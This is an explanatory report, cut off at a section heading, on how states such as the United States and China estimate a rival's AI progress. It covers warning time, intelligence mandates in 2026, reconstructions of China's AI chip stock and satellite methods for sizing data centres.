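# Can a State See a Rival's AI Progress in Time to Respond?

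## What has to be seen, and by when

Assessing a rival's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating from outside which AI systems the rival has, which it could build and what it wants them for. Intelligence services did similar work on foreign bombers, missiles and nuclear programmes in the twentieth century. The main case today is the United States and China. An AI system that finds software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, or that does much of the research on its own successor, could give its owner an advantage the other side is not ready for. Whether the other side can get ready depends on how early it learns of the advance and how quickly it can act on that knowledge.

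### From chips to release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability at a given date. Making one starts with chips that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones, and only a few factories, chiefly in Taiwan, can manufacture the most advanced. Trade in chips leaves evidence in company accounts, customs records, export licences and, where buyers evade export controls, criminal cases. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power.

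The developer, or a cloud company working for it, installs the chips in a data centre. A large data centre needs cooling equipment and as much electricity as a city. Construction takes many months, and satellites can photograph most of it.

The training run then begins. Software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training data well. Later rounds of training reward it for completing tasks. A big run can last months. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Compute means both the processing power used to train, test and run AI systems and the total amount of calculation done with it. Outside the building, a training run is detectable through its electricity use and waste heat, but a data centre busy answering customers' questions can look much the same.

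Knowing how much compute a developer used would still not show how capable its model is. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lets a developer get a more capable model from the same compute. Distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, transfers capability without the original training cost. It leaves traces in the usage logs of the company whose model the developer queried.

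After training, the developer tests the model and often lets its own staff use it for a while, for example to write code. Neither step requires a new building or a purchase, so outsiders learn about them mostly through leaks, spies and what the developer chooses to disclose. The unreleased-model gap is the difference between the best model a developer has internally and the best one outsiders can test.

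Release closes part of that gap. Customers can then query the model over the internet, and if it is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and run and test it on their own machines. Analysts use such tests to calculate a capability lag, the number of months by which one country's best models trail another's on a stated measure. The calculation includes only models that outsiders have tested.

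Evidence of a rival's AI progress is fairly plentiful before training and after release, but thin in between, when the new capability first exists. A commercial developer has reason to keep that interval short because it earns money from release, but a military programme does not have to release anything.

### What a rival has, could build and intends

Present capability is what the rival's models can do now. Tests of released models are the best public evidence of it, but they show only a minimum, since the rival may have better models it hasn't released. Potential is what the rival could build with the chips, electricity, people and methods it has or can get. Chip counts and satellite pictures help analysts estimate potential, but give little evidence of whether the rival has used the hardware well. Intention is what the rival's leaders mean to do, which analysts infer from policy documents,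 budgets and secret information.

Assessors go wrong when they treat evidence on one of these questions as an answer to another. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper by Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), reviews past cases that illustrate this. In 1962 the United States knew that the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles, but it misjudged Soviet intentions and was surprised that Moscow dared to put them in Cuba. In 2002 American intelligence judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. It had treated Saddam Hussein's past use of such weapons, his record of deception and his obstruction of inspectors as evidence of what he possessed. Troops found no such programme after the invasion.

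Current judgements of Chinese AI also mix claims about capability, potential and intention. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models in November, with a classified annex. The committee judged that Chinese open-weight models perform near the frontier, which is a claim about present capability. It also attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, it bears mainly on potential, because a developer that relies on distillation may slow down once American companies cut off its access. The committee also described open-weight release as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, which is a claim about intention. Any one of these claims could be correct while the others are wrong, and each would call for a different response.

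### Usable warning

Seeing an advance is of use only if enough time remains to do something about it. A simple subtraction expresses this:

**Usable warning = (date the advance becomes dangerous − date of detection) − (time to assess + time to decide + time to act)**

The first bracket is the warning time and the second is the response time. A response is in time only if the warning time is longer than the response time.

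An advance becomes dangerous when the rival can use it to do serious harm or to gain a lead that the other side cannot undo. That may be well after the model first runs or, if the developer uses it internally, well before release. Detection is the moment when an assessor first holds evidence that points to the advance. Time to assess runs from detection until the assessor's agency will stand behind a judgement. Time to decide runs from that judgement until leaders have chosen a measure, and time to act runs from that choice until the measure takes effect, which can be long after someone has signed the order.

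The following example uses invented round numbers. A rival's model will become dangerous in month 24, and the countermeasure takes 8 months to work.

| Invented case | Month of detection | Warning time | Assess + decide + act | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts spot a new data centre | 6 | 18 months | 6 + 3 + 8 = 17 | +1 month |
| Same sighting, but leaders wait for confirmation | 6 | 18 months | 6 + 6 + 8 = 20 | −2 months |
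| A leak reveals the finished model | 16 | 8 months | 1 + 2 + 8 = 11 | −3 months |

The leak is far better evidence than the building, but it comes too late. The building gives ten more months of warning, though analysts need some of that time to work out what it is for. Even the one positive result would fall to −1 if the model became dangerous two months sooner. An estimate of usable warning is therefore never more certain than the estimate of the danger date, which is usually the number analysts know least about.

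History gives reasons to expect each term to be worse than planned. Deception delays detection, and fixed assumptions slow assessment. Langan Riekhof and Lin recount that American analysts saw the Communist build-up before the Tet Offensive of 1968 but did not expect a major attack during the holiday. They also trace the shock over the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025 to a similar assumption. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, barriers between agencies kept fragments of evidence apart. Leaders may be busy with something else, think the event improbable, or ignore a warning that does not suit their agenda.

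An early warning can also fail to prompt a timely response. In the foreword to their report, the House chairmen recall that the House intelligence committee warned in 2012 about network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and years later Congress had to pay to remove it. Better intelligence collection would have changed little, because almost all of the delay came after the assessment.

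Warnings can fail in two ways. A missed warning is a failure to detect a real advance, as when India's 1998 nuclear tests surprised other governments. A false alarm is a report of an advance that hasn't happened, as with Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. An agency that requires less evidence before issuing a warning will miss fewer advances but raise more false alarms, and no threshold eliminates both errors. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the state responds. Running further tests on a model does little harm, but sabotaging a rival's project, the threat at the centre of the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), could start a conflict over an advance that never happened.

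### Who makes the estimates

In the United States the work falls first to the intelligence agencies. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads them and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Clayton, a lawyer and former financial regulator, has held the post since 3 August 2026. The agencies can draw on intercepted messages, human sources and classified imagery, which no outside body has, but outsiders can rarely check their conclusions. When CNN asked Clayton in November whether China had obtained restricted American chips, he answered that it appeared so from the facts alleged in an indictment. He gave no chip models or quantities, as Cybernews' *China gained access to advanced AI chips, US intel chief says* notes. His answer is enough to establish that some chips got through, but not to estimate how many.

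The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, including Chinese ones. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI, and its earlier publications carry the old name. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story in Independent en Español. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) also carries this account. Critics fear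 that officials will alter or bury inconvenient findings, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. The end of publication is the more immediate loss for anyone outside government who wants to follow Chinese models.

That British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, in some cases before release and with the developer's cooperation. It is best at assessing what models can do now, especially those of companies that give it access. Among private trackers, the research organisation Epoch AI compiles public data on models, chips and data centres, and explains how it reaches its estimates so that others can correct them. It cannot compel disclosure and has no secret sources.

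Much less is public about the Chinese side. Neither the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, nor the military's own intelligence bodies are known to have published an estimate of how far American developers have come. Some Chinese intelligence collection has come to light through American accusations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an October New York Times report that US intelligence officials had identified a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, as a Chinese intelligence asset. China's open study of American policy is easier to see. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), which analyzes a new American memorandum on AI and national security, appeared in Shanghai 19 days after Trump signed the memorandum. This academic analysis doesn't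 show what Chinese intelligence knows, but it does show how much of American policy anyone can read.

### The American mandates of 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, mostly deals with getting AI into American military and intelligence work faster. One paragraph on foreign AI, section 4(e), orders the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" that threaten American security or competitiveness, along with foreign uses of AI and foreign AI policy. The order covers the whole "AI technology stack", which the memorandum defines as running from chips, servers and cloud services through data and models to applications. The Secretary of State is to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies.

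This instruction to look is broad and leaves the time terms of the formula open. Trump set no deadline for it, though many of the orders around it allow 90 or 120 days, and he did not specify which advances would count as dangerous or how much notice he wanted. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may go further. Elsewhere in the memorandum, he told agencies to speed up procurement to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Some of the people judging foreign models may therefore have been using weaker models than the public could buy.

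On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a second effort, the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to deliver its findings. Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the 120 days began when the members adopted their charter on 15 October, so the findings are due by about 12 February 2027. The charter allows an extension or a handover to an existing agency, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

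The force's reported work is mostly domestic rather than focused on China, even though the head of intelligence chairs it. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", but at the first meeting the members commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned reporting system meant to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and similar trouble at AI companies. Press accounts of the charter mention no estimate of foreign progress, although the White House has released few details. The clearest public order to watch foreign AI is still the paragraph in the June memorandum.

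The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says it will coordinate law enforcement, including against misuse of AI by foreign states, and be the department's contact with Clayton's group. Prosecutions put evidence about smuggling and theft on the public record, and Clayton's answer about the chips relied on one such prosecution, but the task force will not produce estimates.

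Washington and Beijing could also shorten the time to assess by telling each other when something has gone wrong. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents. By mid-November it was not yet working, and senior officials still handled most contact directly, according to Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Such a channel would help with accidents and misunderstandings, but it would do little to reveal an advance that one side wished to hide.

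The mandates may shift again soon. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and chip sales, and that members of both parties are pressing for stricter export controls. The new majority takes over in January, some weeks before the Super Intelligence Force is due to report.

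## Counting a rival's chips

No outsider has an inventory of China's AI chips. Analysts reconstruct one, much as an accountant might reconstruct a warehouse's stock from its receipts:

**Chips available = legal imports + domestic production + smuggled chips + chips rented or owned abroad − chips retired or idle**

The evidence gets worse from left to right. The fullest public estimate for China, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, is in ChinaTalk's spring 2026 article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Much of the article's sales and production data comes from Epoch AI.

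### What the unit measures

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can. This ignores memory, which often limits how quickly a finished model can answer users. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to satisfy export rules, counts as 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably the better chip for running models. H100-equivalents therefore understate how useful a stock with many H20s is for serving customers.

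Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is a public dataset that assigns the world's AI chips to owners, measured in H100-equivalents. Writers who cited it in July 2026 gave a total of 20.2 million, with 15.7 million belonging to named companies and 1.12 million to China, but described these figures as numbers of chips. The Chinese figure is consistent with H100-equivalents, since ChinaTalk's numbers for legal imports and Huawei chips add up to 1.16 million in that unit. At least 3.4 million H100-equivalents had no identified owner, three times the amount credited to China.

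The 1.12 million figure is deliberately partial. It covers chips sold to companies based in China, leaves out smuggled ones, and credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists only one Chinese designer, Huawei, among the suppliers. In October 2026 Epoch released another dataset, which uses customs records to sort chips by country rather than by owner. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in China, including what China made itself, and 72% is in the United States. China's share in the ownership data was under 6%, so the choice of method and period can nearly double it.

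### Legal imports

Legal sales by American companies are the most reliable part of the count, because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies and analysts can estimate chip numbers from their revenue, especially for models made only for the Chinese market. Chinese firms could buy the A100, then Nvidia's best chip, until October 2022, and ChinaTalk estimates that they bought about 198,000. Nvidia then slowed the links between chips to meet the new export limits, and sold about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the US government barred those too. After that, it sold about 1.5 million H20s until April 2025. Including AMD's smaller sales, the total is about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100s, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide.

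In 2026, US approval to sell chips to China no longer meant that the chips would arrive. Trump had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic performance. One condition capped sales to China at half the quantity sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that the rule could permit up to a million chips. By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. The firms had reportedly pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

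In November two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October, but was no longer shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that she gave no reason.

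These two figures are hard to reconcile. A total of $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 per chip, while an eight-chip H200 server was offered in mainland China for about $900,000. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales in other quarters, or it still owned many of the chips, or the stockpile is smaller than Reuters' sources believed. An analyst who counted the whole stockpile as imported would add more chips to China's total than all its earlier legal purchases combined.

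Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. A count limited to data-centre chips would miss them.

### Domestic production

Huawei designs most of China's own AI chips, under the name Ascend. It is not publicly traded and does not publish how many chips it makes. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, told Congress that Huawei would produce at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Epoch AI, in a study updated in September 2026, puts the year's output at 800,000.

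Part of the disagreement may be about what to count. Kessler gave a forecast halfway through the year, while Epoch counts every finished Ascend, including those with foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea. A forecast of what Chinese factories could make alone would be lower. Each 910C also contains two dies, so confusing dies with chips makes a count wrong by a factor of two. Kessler did not publish his method, so it is unclear whether such differences explain a fourfold gap.

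Yield is the share of dies on a silicon wafer that work, and manufacturers keep it secret. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, yield is roughly e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. Each die in the 910C measures about 6.65 square centimetres, so a hypothetical defect rate of 0.1 would give a yield of about 51%, and a rate of 0.2 would give about 26%. An outsider who misjudged the defect rate by that much would misestimate the factory's output by a factor of about two. Huawei cut the dies in its next chip to about 4 square centimetres. Epoch thinks this is probably because Huawei now depends more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose process is less mature.

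Because of this, Epoch estimates output from the supply of the scarcest component, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. Before American controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascends. Epoch expects them to use the last of these in 2026. Its estimate for the year is 1.5 million Ascends: 750,000 that use slower memory instead of HBM, 430,000 that use the stockpile and stacks smuggled in 2025, 240,000 with Chinese HBM, and 80,000 with other smuggled stacks. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects the same total. Those chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to ship. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its share could stay near 1% through 2028.

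ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designers have made 904,000 H100-equivalents in total, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei made about 700,000 of these, and most of the rest came from Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu. If Kessler was right about 2025 and Epoch was wrong, the central estimate would fall by 200,000 to 460,000, depending on which Ascend models Huawei made. The larger cut would put it below ChinaTalk's lower limit.

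### Smuggled chips

A chip bound for a permitted country is legal, and easiest to trace, when it leaves the seller. Smugglers then use front companies and chains of brokers to hide the real user, and false labels to hide the chips in transit. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, explain why so few people trace chips past the first sale. Under American law, sellers face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. The Commerce Department's export control bureau had six officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly could not investigate freely inside China. As head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but Quartz reported that Kessler directly contradicted him.

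Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total, producing a range of estimates. The main inputs were the number of sellers and the number of chips each sold in a year, which they took from reporting by six news outlets. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they call these data patchy and probably unreliable. They estimated that smuggling supplied 1% to 40% of the training compute China acquired that year.

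ChinaTalk extended the method to 2025 and got a median estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents. The median had been 240,000 until March 2026, when American prosecutors announced one large case.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. The first adds up alleged diversions on the export side and scales the sum up to account for undetected cases. The second uses the Chinese side, multiplying the number of sellers by sales per seller, as CNAS did. The first method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 and the second about 700,000. Combined, they give a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two estimates are not fully independent because both use some of the same cases.

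Nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in the alleged diversions comes from two cases. In one, the source of ChinaTalk's revision, prosecutors accuse people connected to Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Summaries of the indictment disagree on the value of shipments in April and May 2025, which the Washington institute FDD (2026) puts at $150 million and Epoch at $510 million. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose former executive American officials called a Chinese intelligence asset. According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inspection of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. Nobody has shown where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. By contrast, a plea agreement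 in another case, Hao Global, covers only 1,776 processors.

Extrapolating from detected cases to total smuggling is even weaker. Epoch assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a rate it based partly on studies of tax evasion. The same detected cases would imply eight times as much smuggling at a detection rate of 10% as at 80%, and Epoch concedes that it can't tell from the evidence which rate is closer to the truth.

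Trade statistics can help estimate smuggling even when no one is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers have less reason to conceal the trade than exporters do. At the price of the Supermicro servers, the $3.2 billion gap would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents shipped through a single country, though some of them may be the servers in that indictment.

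A model's parameters can also hold evidence of which chips it was trained on. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the parameters of leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest the models were trained on Blackwell chips, which succeeded Hopper and which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. They don't show how many chips a developer used, and a Blackwell rented abroad would presumably leave the same pattern as a smuggled one.

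### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). Customs records show such chips as being in Malaysia, and a list of owners shows them as belonging to the company that runs the data centre. Only that company's customer records connect them to China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that if cloud providers track how much China rents in total, they do not publish the figure or, as far as its author knows, share it with the US government.

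ChinaTalk estimated this line by listing known clusters and giving each a range. The largest uncertainty is over a cluster that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk then added allowances for American, European and other Asian data centres, and multiplied the total by a largely guessed factor to cover undiscovered access. The median estimate is 1.03 million H100-equivalents, more than for any other line, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

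The usefulness of these chips is also disputed. ChinaTalk argues that the delay in sending data over long distances probably rules out large-scale training. The Malaysian episode counts against this, since engineers who carry their data to the site don't need a fast link home. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, as a reader of the article argued.

Rented capacity can also disappear quickly. American rules generally allowed such rentals for most of 2026, but on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that large Chinese firms relied on this access. If the rule works, China's total capacity will fall even if no chips move.

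### The ledger for China

The table uses ChinaTalk's figures, in thousands of H100-equivalents, mostly for the end of 2025. The last column shows roughly how old the evidence is by the time outsiders can use it.

| Line | Low | Central | High | Main evidence | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395 | 460 | 570 | Company accounts | 1–4 months |
| Domestic production | 560 | 904 | 1,100 | Company reports, supply of parts | Often 9 months |
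| Smuggled chips | 194 | 452 | 1,345 | Indictments, press, counts of sellers | 4 months to 2 years |
| Rented or owned abroad | 600 | 1,026 | 1,800 | Tender documents, known clusters | Irregular |
| Retired or idle | – | Not deducted | – | None | – |
| **Total** | **1,749** | **2,842** | **4,815** | | |

Chips abroad have the widest range, at 1.2 million, followed by smuggled chips at 1.15 million. Together they account for more than three-quarters of the spread in the total. Using Epoch's smuggling estimate instead of ChinaTalk's raises the central total to about 3.05 million and gives smuggled chips the widest range. Better data on legal sales would barely narrow the total's range.

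ChinaTalk presents 1.8 to 4.8 million as a 90% range, but those limits are the sums of the low and high columns, so all four lines would have to be at their lowest, or all at their highest, to reach them. If the errors are independent, combining them as the square root of the sum of their squares narrows the range to roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. They may not be independent, because a company that can rent freely abroad has less need to smuggle.

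The total is too high because it doesn't deduct chips that are broken or unused. Some of the A100s are up to six years old, and Nvidia doesn't service smuggled clusters. Other chips work but don't perform as well as their users hoped. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. For every 10% of the chips inside China that are broken or unused, the total would fall by about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

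Two outside checks give some support to the central figure. A companion article to ChinaTalk's worked backwards from the compute needed to train and run China's models, and also reached about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared notes only after finishing, but both estimates had wide margins of error. The second check is a reader's comment citing a Chinese government speech, which put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is a thousand trillion FLOP). An H100 performs about one petaFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit, so the official figure equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at 16-bit or 0.8 million at 8-bit. The comment doesn't give the precision, but the 16-bit result is fairly close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

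The age of each figure matters because the totals grow so fast, and some figures come out much later than others. Nvidia took 23 days to publish its sales for the quarter that ended on 25 October, but the Supermicro shipments of spring 2025 became public only in March 2026. The chips sold worldwide each quarter now have about 2.5 times the computing power of those sold a year earlier, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's 2026 output could add 880,000 to the Chinese total, nearly as much as all earlier domestic production. If there are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, they would add a third to the chips inside China once Beijing let them in, which it could decide to do at any time.

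### What China can count

Chinese analysts have an easier task because they hardly need to account for smuggling when they count American chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and all five must report their spending to investors. Developers also announce the power capacity of their data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* uses announcements like these, company filings and analysts' estimates to calculate how much compute OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI use. Epoch publishes its data for free, so analysts in Beijing and Washington can start from the same numbers.

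Renting also makes it hard to tell how many chips each American developer uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, and Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between its own AI research, its other products and its cloud customers. Sales figures also include chips that are not yet in use, because Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to a server assembler, and the finished machines may not start work until weeks or months later. China can therefore estimate the American total fairly well, but not how much of it a particular developer is using for its next model.

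## Finding data centres by satellite and power use

A national count of chips does not show where the chips are or when they will be running. Data centres reveal some of this, because the largest are hard to hide and usually take more than a year to build. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the fullest open method for studying them and explains how to estimate the chips inside from a picture of cooling fans.

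### From cooling fans to chips

Analysts usually find a data centre by starting from a company announcement, news report or social media post and searching the area it names. They rarely find one by scanning a whole country. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts looked there for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has visible cooling equipment with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects it to the grid. This search can miss sites that nobody writes about. Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

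The analysts then identify the type of cooling and count the units. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, they can even count the fans on each unit. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of products to work out how the number and size of the fans relate to the heat a unit can remove. Power follows from this:

**IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* covers two buildings in Utah that Meta cools with dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans. Epoch estimates the buildings' IT power at 133 megawatts (MW).

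This step can go wrong in two ways. The first is misjudging how much heat each unit removes. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be double the model's figure or half of it, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Where Epoch could check the model's result against another figure, the result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Eagle Mountain means 95 to 186 MW. Epoch tuned the model on some of the same reference data, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar designs. The second error is misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was implausible for a building of that size.

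Converting power to chips takes one more division:

**Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)**

The overheads cover the rest of the server and the network. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch usually infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For Eagle Mountain, it assumed Nvidia's B300, which gives a total of 3.00 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. Dividing by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵ gives about 151,000 H100-equivalents. At the B300's rated speed of roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁵, the buildings would hold about 67,000 physical chips, each accounting for about 2 kilowatts.

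The type of chip can affect an estimate of a data centre's computing power more than the fan count does. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Chinese site with Huawei's Ascend chips at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with 0.9 at Eagle Mountain. At Horinger's ratio, Eagle Mountain's 133 MW would support about 63,000 H100-equivalents instead of 151,000. A data centre in China might use Huawei chips, legally imported Nvidia chips or smuggled ones, so an analyst who has only an image could misjudge its computing power by a factor of more than two.

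Analysts date a building by comparing images taken over time. At Eagle Mountain, land clearing began in October 2023. In an image from September 2025, only a few fans were turning and construction equipment was still on site, so Epoch judged that Meta was testing the buildings. It assumed that they would open 90 days later, on 7 December. An image from May 2026 showed many fans turning and cars at the entrances. The buildings could have opened at any point in the eight months between the two images.

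Epoch AI checks its results against permits, company statements and utility documents. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model used these figures to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147. These checks depend on documents that many American local governments put online, so they are harder to repeat where officials publish less.

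### Testing what companies announce

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with public claims about them. Its author had contributed to Epoch's database, so the comparison is not a fully independent test of the method.

In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman and expected it to be operating by the third quarter of 2025. A free satellite image from the day before the announcement showed that work had begun. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and in August the steel still looked incomplete. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the April statement also moved completion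 of the first phase to December 2026, so anyone relying on the first announcement would have expected the site's compute more than a year too early.

The second case, Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, concerned permits rather than a timeline. Its owner, then called xAI and now SpaceXAI, had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. The company began removing turbines after complaints, and a satellite image that October showed 12. The author also estimated the capacity of a new substation at about 150 MW by comparing its size with that of a neighbouring one. This matched the figure the local utility had announced. Epoch's cooling model was less precise, giving estimates of roughly 200 to 500 MW for the whole site, against a published figure of 300 MW.

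Ordinary satellite images are better at showing whether equipment is in place than whether it is running. For signs of activity, analysts look for cars, water vapour above cooling towers, or coloured fringes on spinning fans, which appear because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Thermal infrared sensors record heat more directly, so they could help distinguish a working hall from an empty shell. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out when a site has started operating. A rival state can close its airspace to drones, but satellites orbit above it. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched HotSat-2, whose thermal images have a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects heat from roofs, chillers and substations to be visible at that resolution, but leaves testing this to future research.

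### How small a site can be found

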